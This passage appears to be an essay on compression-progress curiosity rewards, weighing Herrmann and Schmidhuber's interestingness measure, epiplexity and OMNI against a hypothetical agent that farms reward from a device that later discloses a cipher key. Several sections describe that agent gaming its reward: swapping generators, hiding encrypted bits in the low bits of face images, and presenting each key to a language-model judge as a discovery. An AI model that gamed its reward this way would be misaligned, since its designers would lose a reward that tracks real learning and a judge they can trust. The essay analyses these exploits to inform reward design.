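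Koppel proposed a solution in 1987, which Antunes and Fortnow revisited in 2009. The sophistication of the data is the complexity of the simplest set among those that give the shortest total description. It measures the structure in the data apart from their randomness. Herrmann and Schmidhuber picture it using a curve of the best achievable log #A against the complexity allowed for A. The curve falls by at least one bit for every bit of model, and wherever it falls faster, the model has captured some real structure. Sophistication is the complexity after which the curve falls by exactly one bit per bit of model.

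The same picture applies to neural networks. A network that memorises its training data gains about one bit of fit for each bit of complexity in its weights, while one that finds a rule behind many examples gains much more per bit. Keys are inexhaustible because about 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ strings share any given curve, where k is their complexity and m their sophistication. Many strings therefore have the same structure but different random details.

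The ideal measure separates structure from detail in a way that is no use to a designer. (This argument is original, though it agrees with a general theorem that Herrmann and Schmidhuber use.) The encrypted stream belongs to the set of all million-bit strings that some program of at most 5,256 bits prints within a trillion steps. Describing this set probably takes a few hundred bits, and the set has fewer than 2⁵²⁵⁷ members, so describing the stream by its position in the set takes only a few hundred bits more than the shortest description. Within that tolerance, the generator counts as a detail and the stream has almost no sophistication. The same construction works for the record of falling apples, so Newton's law counts as a detail too.

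In general, if a string has sophistication m, the fastest of its shortest programs runs for about BB(m) steps. BB(m), the busy beaver function, is the longest time that any program of m bits can run and still stop, and it grows faster than any function a program can compute. Data therefore have high sophistication only if their shortest program takes an extremely long time to run, which excludes almost everything an agent could hope to learn. Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity avoids this problem because its model has to compute probabilities within a time limit, and no fast program could do that for the set just described. A designer who wanted to reward rules would do better to start from a time-bounded measure like epiplexity.

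### Inventing new generators without end

If the reward counts only rules, the agent can change the generator instead of the key. If it uses a new 5,000-bit generator each time, it earns 994,744 bits per round, nearly as much as before.

The easiest way to get a new generator is to change a constant in an old one. This works until the compressor learns the rule "this cipher, with any constants", after which changing the constants earns the agent nothing. The same applies to elementary cellular automata. If each cell depended on five cells instead of three, there would be about 4.3 billion rules, but a compressor that had learned the family would need only 32 bits to specify any one of them. To keep earning reward, the agent has to find generators outside the families it has learned. Once it has exhausted the constants, it might look for new designs, and then for new hard problems on which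 to base a design.

At that point the activity starts to look like research. Cryptographers study which problems are hard to reverse, and some of their generators rest on number theory. So the remedy pushes the agent from a pointless activity towards one that Schmidhuber would count as mathematics. One of the forum's commenters similarly thought pseudorandom generators less interesting than short mathematical definitions of complicated objects, such as Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. Its definition is short, but no program can compute more than finitely many of its digits. He suggested that collecting as many digits as possible might interest people.

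How far the agent goes in this direction depends on how well its compressor generalises. A compressor that failed to recognise families of rules would treat every altered constant as a new rule, and the agent could earn reward forever by changing constants. A compressor that used the widest family, all programs, would treat every generator and every law of nature as a detail. The scheme produces something like mathematics only between these extremes. Even there, the agent has no reason to prefer a deep new generator to an arbitrary one, except that it may run out of arbitrary ones that look new.

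### Weighting data by importance

Looks's own remedy is to give each kind of data a weight in advance and multiply the progress by it. Compressing a pseudorandom sequence would get a weight of zero, while compressing knowledge found in books or pictures of faces would get a positive one. He calls the result somewhat less elegant but perhaps more practical. He argues that people have such weights too, and that they find even music and mathematics worth compressing only because these are grounded in bodily experience.

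The weight has to be zero or extremely close to it. With a weight of one thousandth and a one-second delay per round, the agent in the earlier example would earn about 91 bits per second from its device. That is less than it would first earn from falling apples, but it would go back to the device once it had learned the law of gravity, because the device's reward never runs out.

An agent can also get around weights on kinds of data by hiding encrypted bits in a kind that has a positive weight. For example (this example is original), a picture of a face might have a million pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness (8 bits). The agent replaces the last bit of every pixel with a bit of its encrypted stream, which changes the brightness by at most one level and leaves the face looking the same. The picture still belongs to a class with a positive weight. When the key arrives, the agent saves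 999,744 bits on the picture. At 10⁵ bits per second, the picture takes 80 seconds to observe, so the agent earns about 12,500 bits per second, or an eighth of the maximum.

To close this gap, the designer would have to weight the patterns instead of the data, so that regularities in the shape of a face count but those in the last bits of its pixels do not. This would require knowing which patterns are worthwhile before the agent has found them. A physicist listing important data in 1850 would hardly have included the faint radiation of uranium salts.

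### Asking a model of human interest

A language model could pick out the worthwhile patterns, so nobody would have to write the list. OMNI, by Zhang and colleagues, relies on the idea that such a model has learned human notions of novelty and worth from its training text. A model that rates repeats of a task as boring when only a number changes would probably rate the hundredth key of the same cipher as boring too.

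Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that this works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. Their main objection is that OMNI in effect selects what a person would want to learn next. People and current AI systems learn in very different ways and start with different knowledge, so what helps a person progress may not help a machine. They also argue that a language model has no special access to the limits of its own compression. In *Position*, an earlier version of their argument, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call its way of assessing data an "external social heuristic". They add that a system meant to learn without people should be able to find progress in fields that human intuition has not explored, where a language model may not be able to tell a promising direction from a dead end.

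These objections matter if the designer wants the machine to learn as much as possible. They matter much less if the designer is worried about farming, because the reason to use a model of human interest is then to have a standard other than the machine's own progress. Objecting that this standard is external only restates why the designer chose it. The designer still has to accept the loss in unexplored fields.

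A harder problem is that an agent rewarded by a judge can exploit the judge's mistakes. An agent that could write its own project descriptions, unlike the one in OMNI, would gain by presenting each new key as a new discovery. It could also search for whatever the judge wrongly rates as interesting.

Some researchers treat interest as something that arises between agents, for example when several models disagree about an object. Lehman and Stanley (2012) suggested that an artefact may be interesting because it is hard to produce and so proves the effort behind it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that involving several agents only spreads the problem among them, since each still has to judge where progress is likely. Treating effort as a sign of interest makes matters worse in the key game, because a key found by brute force is excellent proof of effort.

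### Predicting future progress

Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as the compression progress a learner can expect from engaging further with an object. Existing measures, including compression progress itself, show what a learner has gained only after it has done the work, but a learner choosing among many objects needs to know beforehand which are worth further work. The two researchers also ask whether past progress on an object predicts future progress.

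Their mathematical learner studies one string and considers models in order of complexity. So far it has considered every model with a complexity below t. The last model that brought a real gain had complexity m, and the string's best description is now k bits long. The stagnation length, t − m, measures how far the learner has searched since then. What the learner should expect next depends on which strings it is likely to meet, so they work through three priors, which they explain using the example of a monkey at a typewriter.

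- **Length prior.** The monkey types the string itself. A string of length |x| has probability 2^−(2|x|+2), because it types every bit twice and adds two bits to mark the end.
- **Algorithmic prior.** The monkey types a program, and the string is what the program prints. Its probability is the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that print it, so strings with short programs are likely.
- **Speed prior.** The monkey first types a time limit and then a program, and the output is empty if the program does not finish in time. Slow programs thus count for less, as they do under the time-charged cost.

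The main proof counts strings. About 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ strings have a curve that makes no further gain after m. About 2ᵏ⁻ᵗ have a curve that makes another gain, at position t or later. All these strings have the same length, so the length prior gives them equal probability, and the chance of another gain is about 2^−(t−m). Each extra bit of stagnation halves that chance. The formula is exact only up to a factor that grows as a power of the string's length, so it is informative only after a stagnation much longer than the logarithm of that length.

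| Prior | Chance of another gain | Expected saving if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 2^−(t−m) | about 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | about 2^−(t−m), but higher than under the length prior by a factor of about k − t − 1 | about (k − t)/2 bits |
| Speed | about 0 | about (k − t + 1)/2 bits |

For a 1,000-bit description and a search that has reached 100-bit models, another gain is about 900 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. The expected saving from that gain is about 450 bits instead of 2, so the expected progress is about 200,000 times greater. Under both priors, most of the expected progress lies just beyond the point the search has reached, so both imply favouring the object with the most recent gain, whatever its size.

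The speed prior leaves almost no hope of finding a shorter description, because in a world that favours fast programs, the search would already have found one. Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute this partly to their time scale. Their theory uses the busy beaver function to convert a model's complexity into running time, so one more bit of search can correspond to more computing time than anyone will ever have. They defend this choice because it makes the results independent of any particular computer, but they concede that most of the running times are unachievable.

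### Tests on three small computers

To see whether the pattern holds at realistic running times, they ran every program up to a certain length on three very different systems, each able in principle to carry out any computation. They stopped any program that took more than 100,000 steps.

| System | How it computes | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Repeatedly delete two symbols from the front of a word and add others at the end, depending on the first symbol deleted | about 120 million |
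| Rule 110 | A cellular automaton, here on a ring of 512 cells, which stops when a state recurs | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A programming language with eight one-character instructions, of which they used seven | about 2.3 billion |

When several programs printed the same output, the researchers could plot how its shortest description shrank as they allowed more running time. They weighted the outputs by the three priors. In all three systems, the average remaining progress fell as the time since the last progress grew, and more progress remained under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, the prospects for further progress were better than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

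The trend appeared in three very different systems, which is good evidence that it does not depend on busy beaver running times. But the programs, at most 25 bits for Rule 110 and 11 instructions for Brainfuck, were all too small to contain a cipher with a 256-bit key. The experiments also show when a shorter program exists, but not how long a learner would take to find it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber do not test data whose explanation someone deliberately withholds.

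### A stream whose key is due

On this account, an agent that strictly followed the curve would tend to leave an encrypted stream before it saw its first key. (This application is original.) Ten seconds before the device discloses the key, the agent sees a million bits that have not shrunk at all, so it should expect little from the stream and look at something else.

Their formal learner would also show no gain when the key arrived, because its curve drops as soon as a short program exists, even if no learner has found it yet.

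A real agent, however, can also judge by content. Herrmann and Schmidhuber anticipate the objection that their account ignores what an object is about, and answer that knowing the content amounts to having a better prior. An agent can learn from experience that long study of mathematical proofs tends to yield progress, and that noisy data soon stop yielding it. It can learn about key devices in the same way. If 99 streams in a row have collapsed when their keys arrived, a standard rule of thumb (add one to the successes and two to the trials) puts the chance for the next stream at 100 in 101. The expected progress is then about 990,000 bits, more than any apple, painting or theorem offers with such certainty.

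The better the agent predicts progress, the more attractive the device becomes. The prediction is accurate, since the progress will occur. Herrmann and Schmidhuber aimed to solve a different problem, how to direct effort to where learning is possible. Any flaw in the reward carries over to a forecast of it.

A designer might discourage farming by rewarding only progress beyond what the agent forecast, since the device would then yield no reward once its schedule was familiar. But if the forecasts are accurate on average, the amounts by which progress exceeds and falls short of them cancel out. Every activity then has an expected reward of zero, so the agent has no more reason to study physics than to stare at a wall.

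Herrmann and Schmidhuber end by discussing worlds where learning could continue indefinitely. Weather, living things, the Mandelbrot set and the Game of Life seem to have regularities at every scale, with each discovery opening up further puzzles. They expect a long history of progress to be a better guide to such objects than the most recent gain alone, but they have not yet worked out which prior would favour these objects. A key device also has a long and perfectly steady history of progress, so an agent that relied on history alone could mistake it for an object of this kind. To tell them apart, the agent would have to notice that a key, unlike a discovery about the weather, never makes the next stream easier to understand.
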